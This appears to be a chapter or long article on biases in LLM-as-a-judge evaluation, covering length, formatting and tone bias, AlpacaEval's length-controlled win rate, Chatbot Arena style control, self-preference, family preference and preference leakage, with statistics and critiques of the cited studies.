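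GPT-4, Claude and 377 crowd workers compared the versions in both orders, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
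| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| No factual errors but poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

GPT-4 rated long correct answers 386 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to a win rate of about 90%. The gaps for crowd workers and experts correspond to 67% and 68%. GPT-4 also preferred long answers with several minor errors, mostly invented names or wrong numbers, to short correct ones, while the experts rated the two about equally. GPT-4 did better than the crowd workers on long answers with major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The crowd workers rated even these answers above short correct ones.

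GPT-4's gap is larger, but relative to the full range of its ratings, its preference for length was about as strong as the experts'. GPT-4 rarely declared a tie and people often did, so all of its ratings are further apart. They range over 900 points from the best version to the worst, compared with 330 for the experts and 170 for the crowd workers. The gap between long and short correct answers is 43% of that range for GPT-4, 40% for the experts and 71% for the crowd workers.

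The experiment also does not show that GPT-4 favors padding. A correct answer of 100 words usually contains more useful advice than one of 50, and the prompt included level of detail among the factors to consider.

### Padding that adds nothing

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested how a judge treats answers that are longer but no more informative. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original list. An answer with five points therefore became one with ten, five of which were repeats. The judge then compared the padded answer with the original answer.

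GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). These results are clear evidence of a length bias in the two weaker judges. The result for GPT-4 is encouraging but limited. With only 23 answers, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Repeating a whole list is also a crude form of padding, and a judge that detects it may still favor an answer that spreads the same content over more sentences. Ties did not count as failures, although most readers would presumably prefer the version without the repeats.

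Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tried subtler padding on a larger scale, as one of 12 tests in a suite called CALM. They used 500 questions on mathematics and science, each with a good answer and a weaker one. A language model lengthened one of the two answers without adding new content, and the researchers counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. They also repeated the comparison with the original answers to see how often the verdict changed without padding.

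| Judge | Same verdict on repeating | Same verdict after padding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% |

Padding changed more verdicts than chance did for all four judges, though only slightly for GPT-4o. The table does not show the direction of the changes, and in a further test with longer padding, some judges became less likely to choose the wordier answers. The effects are much smaller than the 91.3% for GPT-3.5 in the list test, probably because that test compared two answers with the same content. Here one answer was clearly better, so a small bonus for length seldom decided the result. As with position bias, length bias should matter most when a developer compares two similar models.

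### Asking a model to be concise or detailed

Length bias becomes a practical problem when a developer can raise a benchmark score just by making a model write more. Dubois and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. They had several models answer each instruction three times: normally, when asked for as much detail as possible, and when asked to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

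One sentence in the prompt, asking for concise or detailed answers, changed the win rate by more than the difference between many models. GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers have a win rate of 50% by definition, because they are compared with themselves. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was concise and rose to 64.3% when it was detailed. Claude 2.1 went from 9.2% to 24.4%, so its detailed answers scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo's concise ones.

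This shows that the benchmark is easy to manipulate, but not how much of the 41-point change was bias. Some concise answers may have left out things a reader would want, and some detailed ones may have been more helpful. Separating the effect of content from that of length would require human votes on the same answers.

The leaderboard results suggest that developers may have exploited the effect, knowingly or not. In March 2024, a fine-tuned Mistral model had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0% and GPT-4 at 23.6%, with answers nearly twice as long as theirs.

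### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Dubois and colleagues corrected the scores by asking what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They answered this with a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how several factors together affect the probability of an outcome. Here the outcome is that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's:

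P(win) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. It gives 50% when z is 0, more when z is positive and less when z is negative. Here, z is the sum of three terms.

- The model term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the length of its answers.
- The length term depends on Δ, the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of these differences, expresses the gap in typical units. The function tanh then flattens large gaps: a gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and no gap gives more than 1. An answer that is already far longer thus gains almost nothing from further text. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for that model.
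- The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. γ is that difficulty, and ψ is how strongly it affects this model's chances. It does not correct for anything, but it makes the other estimates more precise.

A program first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from the verdicts on all models. It then fits θ, φ and ψ to the verdicts on each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

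To get the corrected win rate, the program sets Δ to 0, as if both answers had the same length. This removes the length term, since tanh(0) is 0. The program then calculates the probability of winning for each instruction from the other two terms and averages the results. The length term is still needed during fitting, because without it θ would include whatever advantage the model had gained from the length of its answers.

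Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, an instruction term of 0 and a length coefficient of 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, so z is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, and the probability of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.36)) = 59%. Without the length term, z is −0.4 and the probability is 40%, so the model appears better than the baseline only because its answer is longer. If its answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, z would be −1.16 and the probability 24%.

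With the formula, as with an ordinary win rate, a model compared with itself gets 50%, and if model X beats model Y 60% of the time, Y beats X 40% of the time. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not guarantee either property.

The next table shows the win rates from the experiment with concise and detailed answers, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
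| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

The correction shrank the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 41 points to about 10. Asking the model for detail now raised its score by only 1.6 points, but asking for brevity still lowered it by 8.1. The remaining drop may be justified if the concise answers left out useful content. On the leaderboard, the long-winded Mistral model fell to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus rose to 40.4% and GPT-4 to 38.1%. The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

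### Where the correction can fail

The regression treats useful length and padding the same way. Suppose a judge has no length bias, and a model writes longer answers only where the user needs extra steps, which is half the time. The model wins 70% of the time with the longer answers and 40% with the rest. Its overall win rate of 55% reflects the quality of its answers, but the regression would attribute the 30-point difference to length and lower the corrected win rate to about 40%. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the method's assumption that users want answers compared at equal length.

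The method can also make the opposite error. It estimates the length effect by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. If a developer padded every answer by about the same amount, there would be little variation to compare, and much of the unearned advantage would end up in the model term.

A developer could also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the answers of equal length won, so the regression predicted a high win rate at equal length. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%.

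To limit this, the researchers added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the program attributes bad results to the model's quality before length. The corrected win rate for the cut answers fell to 12.2%, still 8.5 points too high. Another method, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, did far worse: the same trick gained 40.8 points.

The shape of the length effect is also an assumption. AlpacaEval's formula treats a 20-word gap the same whether the answers have 20 and 40 words or 500 and 520. Chatbot Arena's correction, described below, instead divides the gap by the combined length of the two answers. That gives 20/60 = 0.33 in the first case and 20/1,020 = 0.02 in the second, which is probably closer to how readers notice length. AlpacaEval's formula also uses the same length coefficient for a given model on every kind of request, although extra text may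 improve an explanation but spoil a slogan.

### Lists, headings and bold type

Longer answers also tend to have more lists, headings and bold type, so correcting for length alone may miss part of the problem. When only one of two answers contained a list, *AlpacaEval*'s GPT-4 judge preferred that answer 69% of the time and crowd workers did so 61% of the time. This eight-point gap is twice the gap for length. However, an answer with a list is often the longer one, and the figures do not separate the effect of lists from that of length.

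Dubois and colleagues suggest adding such features to the regression as extra terms. The Chatbot Arena team did this for its human votes in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method, called style control. It adds answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings. Each model's rating then reflects its strength when answers are equal in length and formatting.

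Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. The team cautions that the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the statistical model would count some of that quality as an effect of style.

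Style control shows that voters also reward length and formatting, so agreement with the Arena's unadjusted votes cannot prove that a judge is free of these biases. Style control can also be extended to other features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena (the Arena's later name) added the number of emojis and a five-level measure of how positive or negative an answer sounds.

### Tone, citations and errors

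Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judges' overall scores correlated most strongly with their scores for style. They changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge also rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

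These numbers don't prove that style determined the verdicts. The judge gave all the scores in the same reply, and a judge that prefers an answer for any reason may also rate its style highly. The researchers' second experiment is more informative because they altered the answers. They made four new versions of the answers from the best-scoring model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote three of them, one concise, one sarcastic, and one bland and repetitive, with instructions not to change any facts. For the fourth, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand.

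| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland and repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 50 would thus fall to 43.5 if every answer contained a false statement, and to 2 if every answer had a sarcastic tone. The judge in this experiment was the small GPT-4o mini, so GPT-4 might have caught more of the errors. Sarcasm is also a larger change than a single wrong fact, which leaves most of an answer intact. It affects every sentence, and the rewriting prompt asked for an obnoxious and irritating tone that most users would dislike. Even so, if a benchmark deducts so little for a serious error in every answer, developers have more reason to polish the tone than to check the facts.

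The ratings from Wu and Aji's experiment suggest that GPT-4 also valued fluency over factual accuracy. It rated factually correct answers with poor grammar at 771 and fluent answers with major factual errors at 861. The experts rated the correct answers higher, at 1108 against 892. Rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately improved GPT-4's evaluations, especially of accuracy, but did little to improve the crowd workers' evaluations.

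Ye and colleagues tested tone by having a model rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or afraid. GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, compared with 99% when it judged the same answers again unchanged, and GPT-4o kept its verdict in 70%. The judges generally rated answers lower when they sounded emotional, so rewriting the better answer made their verdicts less accurate and rewriting the worse one made them more accurate. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. Both this pattern and the heavy penalty for sarcasm favour answers in the even, polite tone that chatbots normally use.

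The effect of invented sources varied more between models. Ye and colleagues added made-up citations to answers in 150 pairs. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in 79% of cases, compared with 93% when the test was simply repeated, and ChatGPT did so in 66%, compared with 91%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 85% and 86%, so the citations changed barely more verdicts than chance. Fake books and quotations influenced the judges more than fake web addresses. In some written explanations, the judge gave the citations as a reason for its preference, so a reader could have caught the mistake.

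Judges may be able to help with such checks, because padding and suspicious citations, unlike position bias, are visible in a single prompt. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to look for possible biases in a judging prompt, it identified padding in 90% of cases and suspicious citations in 84%. But a judge that can detect padding may still be influenced by it, and the standard MT-Bench prompt already included an instruction to disregard length.

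### The near-zero result of the 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and concluded that length bias had become small. On 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including GPT-4o mini (0.010), GPT-4o (0.003) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.003). They recommend that developers stop treating length bias as a main concern with ordinary pairwise prompts, but caution that they used only one prompt and that the bias may reappear with others.

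The correlations are too low to be believable. On MT-Bench, human raters usually preferred the longer answer, largely because the better models wrote more. The audited judges agreed with those raters about 80% to 85% of the time, excluding ties, so they should have chosen the longer answer clearly more often than not, even without any length bias. If a judge chooses the longer answer 64% of the time, as AlpacaEval's crowd workers did, the correlation between being longer and winning is 0.28. A correlation of 0.01 would mean the judge chooses the longer answer 50.5% of the time.

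Chance should also have produced more variation. With 2,391 pairs, a measured correlation typically falls about 0.02 from zero when the true correlation is zero. All 21 values in the audit were within about 0.01 of zero. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but such uniformly small values suggest that something in the calculation cancelled the effect.

One possible cause is how the audit combined the two answer orders. In the table's example, answer A is 200 words longer than answer B, and the judge always prefers the longer answer. The script records the verdict by position but does not reverse the length difference when the answers swap places.

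| Order | Verdict | Correct difference (first minus second) | Difference without reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | First answer wins | +200 | +200 |
| B first | Second answer wins | −200 | +200 |

When a judge sees the same two answers in both orders and picks the longer one each time, the correlation between length difference and verdict is 1, provided the sign of the difference is reversed when the answers are swapped. Without the reversal, the same difference is paired once with a win for the first answer and once with a win for the second, so the correlation is 0. Any judge that picks the same answer in both orders would then appear to have no length bias, however strongly it preferred long answers.

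Norman and colleagues define the measure but do not explain how they coded the swapped pairs, so this explanation is a guess, though it would account for both the tiny values and the lack of variation. Even a correctly calculated correlation would test only the first of the three claims, that judges prefer longer answers, because it uses neither human votes on the same pairs nor padded answers. The audit is weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

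*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) still treats length bias as unsolved and tests ways of correcting a judge for it and other biases. Before correction, the error measure for length bias was 22.5% on one dataset and 16.2% on another, compared with 12.3% and 16.1% for position bias. The paper's own method reduced the length figures to 5.6% and 4.5%. Standard methods of adjusting a judge's probabilities removed most of the position error but left more than half of the length error on both datasets.

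*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) gives judges the same scientific ideas in different writing styles and finds that style influences their evaluations. Like the padded-list test, it keeps the content fixed, so differences in the judges' scores cannot come from better ideas.

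## Self-preference

Self-preference, which some papers call self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality merits. If GPT-4 ranks its own answers first, they may be the best ones. The ranking shows self-preference only if GPT-4 would have ranked equally good answers from another model lower. Researchers can expose position bias by swapping the order of two answers, but they cannot swap the authors while keeping the text the same, because another model would have written a different answer.

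Two similar biases can distort a benchmark even if the judge never grades its own answers. Family preference is a tendency to favour related models, for example when GPT-4 grades GPT-3.5. Preference leakage is a tendency to favour models trained on text generated by the judge or a related model.

Self-preference does not always change a ranking. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, so if GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers, every tested model's win rate falls. The models' order changes only if some win rates fall more than others, for example because some models write less like GPT-4 Turbo.

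### An inconclusive result from 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and human raters gave to the six MT-Bench models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than the human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25 points higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had little data and the differences were small, so they drew no conclusion about self-preference.

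Even a reliable 10-point gap would have had several possible causes. GPT-4 usually wrote longer answers than the weaker models, so a judge with a length bias would have favoured GPT-4's answers even if it had no preference for its own writing. Zheng and colleagues noted that a controlled experiment is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

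### Recognising one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 2 7B also summarised each article, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail.

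Each model was then given an article with two summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. The researchers asked it in one request to pick the summary it had written, and in another to pick the one it preferred. They recorded the probability that the model gave to its own summary and averaged it over both orders of the summaries. A score of 0.5 means that the model did not distinguish its own summaries from the others, and 1 means that it always chose its own with full confidence.

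| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 preferred its own summary in both orders for 88% of the pairs and the other summary in both orders for 3%. On XSUM, the figures were 59% and 18%. All three models were worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 still did so with some accuracy. Even GPT-4 rarely identified any summary as its own, including those it had written.

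The preference scores do not measure bias, because the study did not control for quality. GPT-4 may well have written better summaries than Llama 2 7B. Its summaries may also have been better than the human ones, some of which string together quotations that make little sense without the article. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was a human summary.

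Panickssery and colleagues give an indirect argument that some of the preference was undeserved. If two models judged the same pairs of their summaries by quality alone and agreed, their preferences for their own work would add up to 1. The sums were above 1, so on some pairs each model preferred its own summary, and at least one of them was wrong. The sums do not show which model was biased.

### The fine-tuning experiment

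To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on other XSUM articles rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90. The same training also raised its scores on CNN/DailyMail articles, from 0.48 to 0.74 for recognition and from 0.43 to 0.75 for preference. Across the trained versions, preference increased roughly linearly with recognition.

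Training could also have raised both scores by improving the models' summaries. To check this, the researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after training, and the judges slightly preferred the earlier ones.

Another explanation, that the models repeat their trained answer whatever the question, is harder to rule out. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer of two summaries, and these models fell on the same line. The version of GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on that collection. Its own summaries were probably the shorter ones, and it seems to have kept picking the longer summary for both questions. A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise keep picking it when asked about quality. Its two scores would then rise together even if recognition plays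 no part in its normal judgments.

Panickssery and colleagues tested how GPT-4 responds to labels naming the author of each summary, but did not fine-tune it. With correct labels, GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73. With the labels swapped, it fell to 0.32, meaning that GPT-4 favoured the summary that carried its name. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.89. Authorship labels can therefore affect GPT-4's verdict, but benchmarks normally hide the authors' names. The researchers describe their evidence for a causal link as initial and incomplete.

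It is also unclear how far the results apply to chat. Summaries of the same article have similar content and length, so they differ mainly in style, while two answers to an open-ended request can differ in almost everything. The paper cites earlier work that found different results on other tasks. GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5 on question answering, and it picked out its own short fables less than half the time.

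### GPT-4 and the voters of Chatbot Arena

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied chat answers and used human votes as the measure of quality. Their formula compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

A judge scores 0 if it misses its own good answers as often as it misses other models' good answers. It scores 1 if it always picks its own answer, and below 0 if it undervalues its own answers.

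The researchers applied the formula to eight models, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (about 42.5%). The difference of 0.52 was the highest of the eight. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B came next, and three models had negative values.

This number makes the bias's effect on GPT-4's win rate look larger than it is. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 cases (90%), and the voters chose it in 88%, so by this count GPT-4 raised its own win rate by about two percentage points.

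Even a judge that always picks the better answer can get a high value from this formula if it usually writes the better answer and the votes are noisy. Suppose its answers are better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. They then prefer the judge's answer in 820 pairs and are right in 810 of them. They prefer the other answer in 180 pairs and are right in only 90. The judge agrees with 99% of the votes for its own answers and 50% of the votes for the other answers, which gives a "bias" of 0.49. GPT-4's value of 0.52 could therefore reflect strong self-preference or very little.

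### Recognition or familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges do not need to recognise their own answers to favour them. A judge may simply prefer text that it finds predictable, and its own text tends to be the most predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i before seeing it. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token one quarter. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model.

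The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested the other six models. Four of them preferred the less surprising answer more strongly than the voters did. These four favoured predictable answers about equally whether or not they had written them. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did.

Answers that are predictable to the judge but that it did not write should gain nothing if self-preference depends on recognition, and as much as the judge's own answers if it depends on familiarity. The results for these four models roughly matched the familiarity prediction.

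*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment where no judge rated its own answers. A judge from each of four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the families' answers to 194 prompts in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments.

The researchers measured family preference by comparing the scores that different judges gave to the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. Yi's answers got 49.7% and 42.1%, the same gap. All four families gained from a related judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing how a judge rates its own family with how it rates the others gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but this mostly reflects quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest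 and Yi's the weakest.

Text from a judge's own model family was also much easier for it to predict. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the same family and −1.38 for text from others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this does not prove predictability causes the preference, since something else could make a text both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be rated highly.

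Familiarity has more support than recognition as an explanation of self-preference when the authors' names are hidden from the judge, but the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, not GPT-4. The two explanations may overlap, because a model might recognise its own text by how predictable it is. A decisive experiment would change an answer's predictability without changing its quality, which Awuni and colleagues recommend as the next step.

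### Favouring wrong answers

There is much less doubt about an answer's quality when the answer can be checked. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compare their own solutions with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. The tasks were mathematics, multiple-choice and programming problems, so a script could check which solution was right.

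Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. The researchers looked at pairs with exactly one correct solution. When the largest Qwen and Llama models picked their own solution, it was correct more than 95% of the time on mathematics and about 81% to 89% of the time on the other two tasks.

Judges did much worse when their own solution was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5 72B still picked its own solution in 86% of these cases on mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Larger models produced fewer wrong solutions, but were more likely to pick them over correct ones.

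Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether this is self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to detect errors in another model's solution. As a control, they took each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, found another model whose answer was also worse than the rival's, and had the judge compare that substitute answer with the rival's. They counted only the extra support the judge gave its own answer, compared with the substitute, as self-preference.

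On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B as a judge gave its own wrong solutions roughly a 54% chance of being the better one, and other models' wrong solutions roughly 34%. The 34 points reflect poor judgment in general, so only the remaining 20 points can be self-preference. Only 20 questions were available for this comparison.

| Judge | Task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
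|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| "GPT-4" | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| "GPT-4" | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

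Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured remained after the control. The body of the paper and its results support this figure, although the abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% remained. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Several larger models still showed substantial self-preference, including on open-ended instructions.

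The summary rows bear directly on the study by Panickssery and colleagues. When the judge's own summary was the worse one, the judge gave it less support than other models' weak summaries. This contradicts the idea that the judge favors its own bad work, but the evidence is limited. The paper's list of models names GPT-4o, so the rows marked "GPT-4" may not refer to the original GPT-4. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and the two collections supplied only 59 and 104 cases. The control matches summaries only by whether they lost to the same rival, so the judge's own summary may have been worse than the substitute.

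### Why larger judges can look both better and worse

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about size. They compared the win rate each judge gave its own answers with the win rate those answers got from a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and the 14B version by 2.1. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, so it was a usable but imperfect measure of quality.

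A formula from Roytburg and colleagues helps to reconcile the findings:

overrating = (share of losses × chance of picking itself after a loss) − (share of wins × chance of picking the other after a win)

Suppose a strong model has the better answer 90% of the time. It picks its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is worse, and rejects it in 5% of the cases where it is better. It therefore overstates its win rate by 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 3.5 points. A weak model that has the better answer 40% of the time, with corresponding error rates of 60% and 20%, overstates its win rate by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 28 points. The strong model picks its own worse answers at a higher rate, but it has so few of them that its win rate barely changes.

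The overall effect of self-preference matters most for a benchmark score, but a developer who uses a model to find its own errors should care more about how the model behaves when it is wrong.

### Separating self-preference with human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated self-preference in single-answer grading. Nine models answered 596 prompts for summaries and open-ended questions, and three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then graded the answers. A regression described each grade as follows, with a further adjustment for the quality being rated:

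grade = judge's general leniency + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model)

The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ measures self-preference, and λ measures family preference. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and the judges are neither lenient nor strict, an answer that humans rate 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.40 from an unrelated judge.

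GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B graded its own answers too harshly. Adjusting for length made almost no difference. The self-preference of the two stronger models was around 0.02, which matters because the average grades mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. It was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could reverse their order.

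Noise in the human ratings may have inflated these estimates. If the ratings don't fully capture the difference in quality between a strong model and a weak one, part of that difference can appear as self-preference in the regression when the strong model grades itself. The researchers checked this by replacing the human ratings with ratings from unrelated model judges and found similar results.

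### Preference leakage

A developer can avoid self-preference by never letting a judge grade itself, but the tested model may still share the judge's habits. Many developers train small models on a stronger model's answers, and *UltraFeedback* showed that GPT-4's scores could also serve as training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its output.

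In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, were then trained on each set of answers. For each pair of copies, the two models that had supplied the training answers compared the copies' responses to prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

The preference leakage score measures how far each teacher's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' ratings of that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rating is 20% above it. If Gemini's rating of its own student is also 20% above the average, the score for the pair is 20%.

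| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |

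The effect is large in every pair that includes Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A score near zero means only that the two judges agree about the students. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have similar preferences, and comparing them would not reveal a bias they share.

Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average leakage score was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged. It fell to 8.9% with close relatives as judges (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to 2.8% with older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The score was also lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers' only role in training was to choose between two answers that the student had written. It grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

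The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers. GPT-4o identified its student's answers 41% of the time when it saw one answer and 52% when it saw two, which is no better than guessing. A small trained classifier sorted the answers by teacher with 82.4% accuracy, so the students had picked up distinguishable patterns from their teachers. A judge can apparently favour these patterns without identifying their source, which is further evidence that the preference comes from familiarity rather than recognition.

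There is little evidence from actual leaderboards. Li, Sun and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, than with human voters. Three models are too few to establish a bias, and Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations rather than directly on GPT-4 Turbo's output.

### Other judges, panels and rewording

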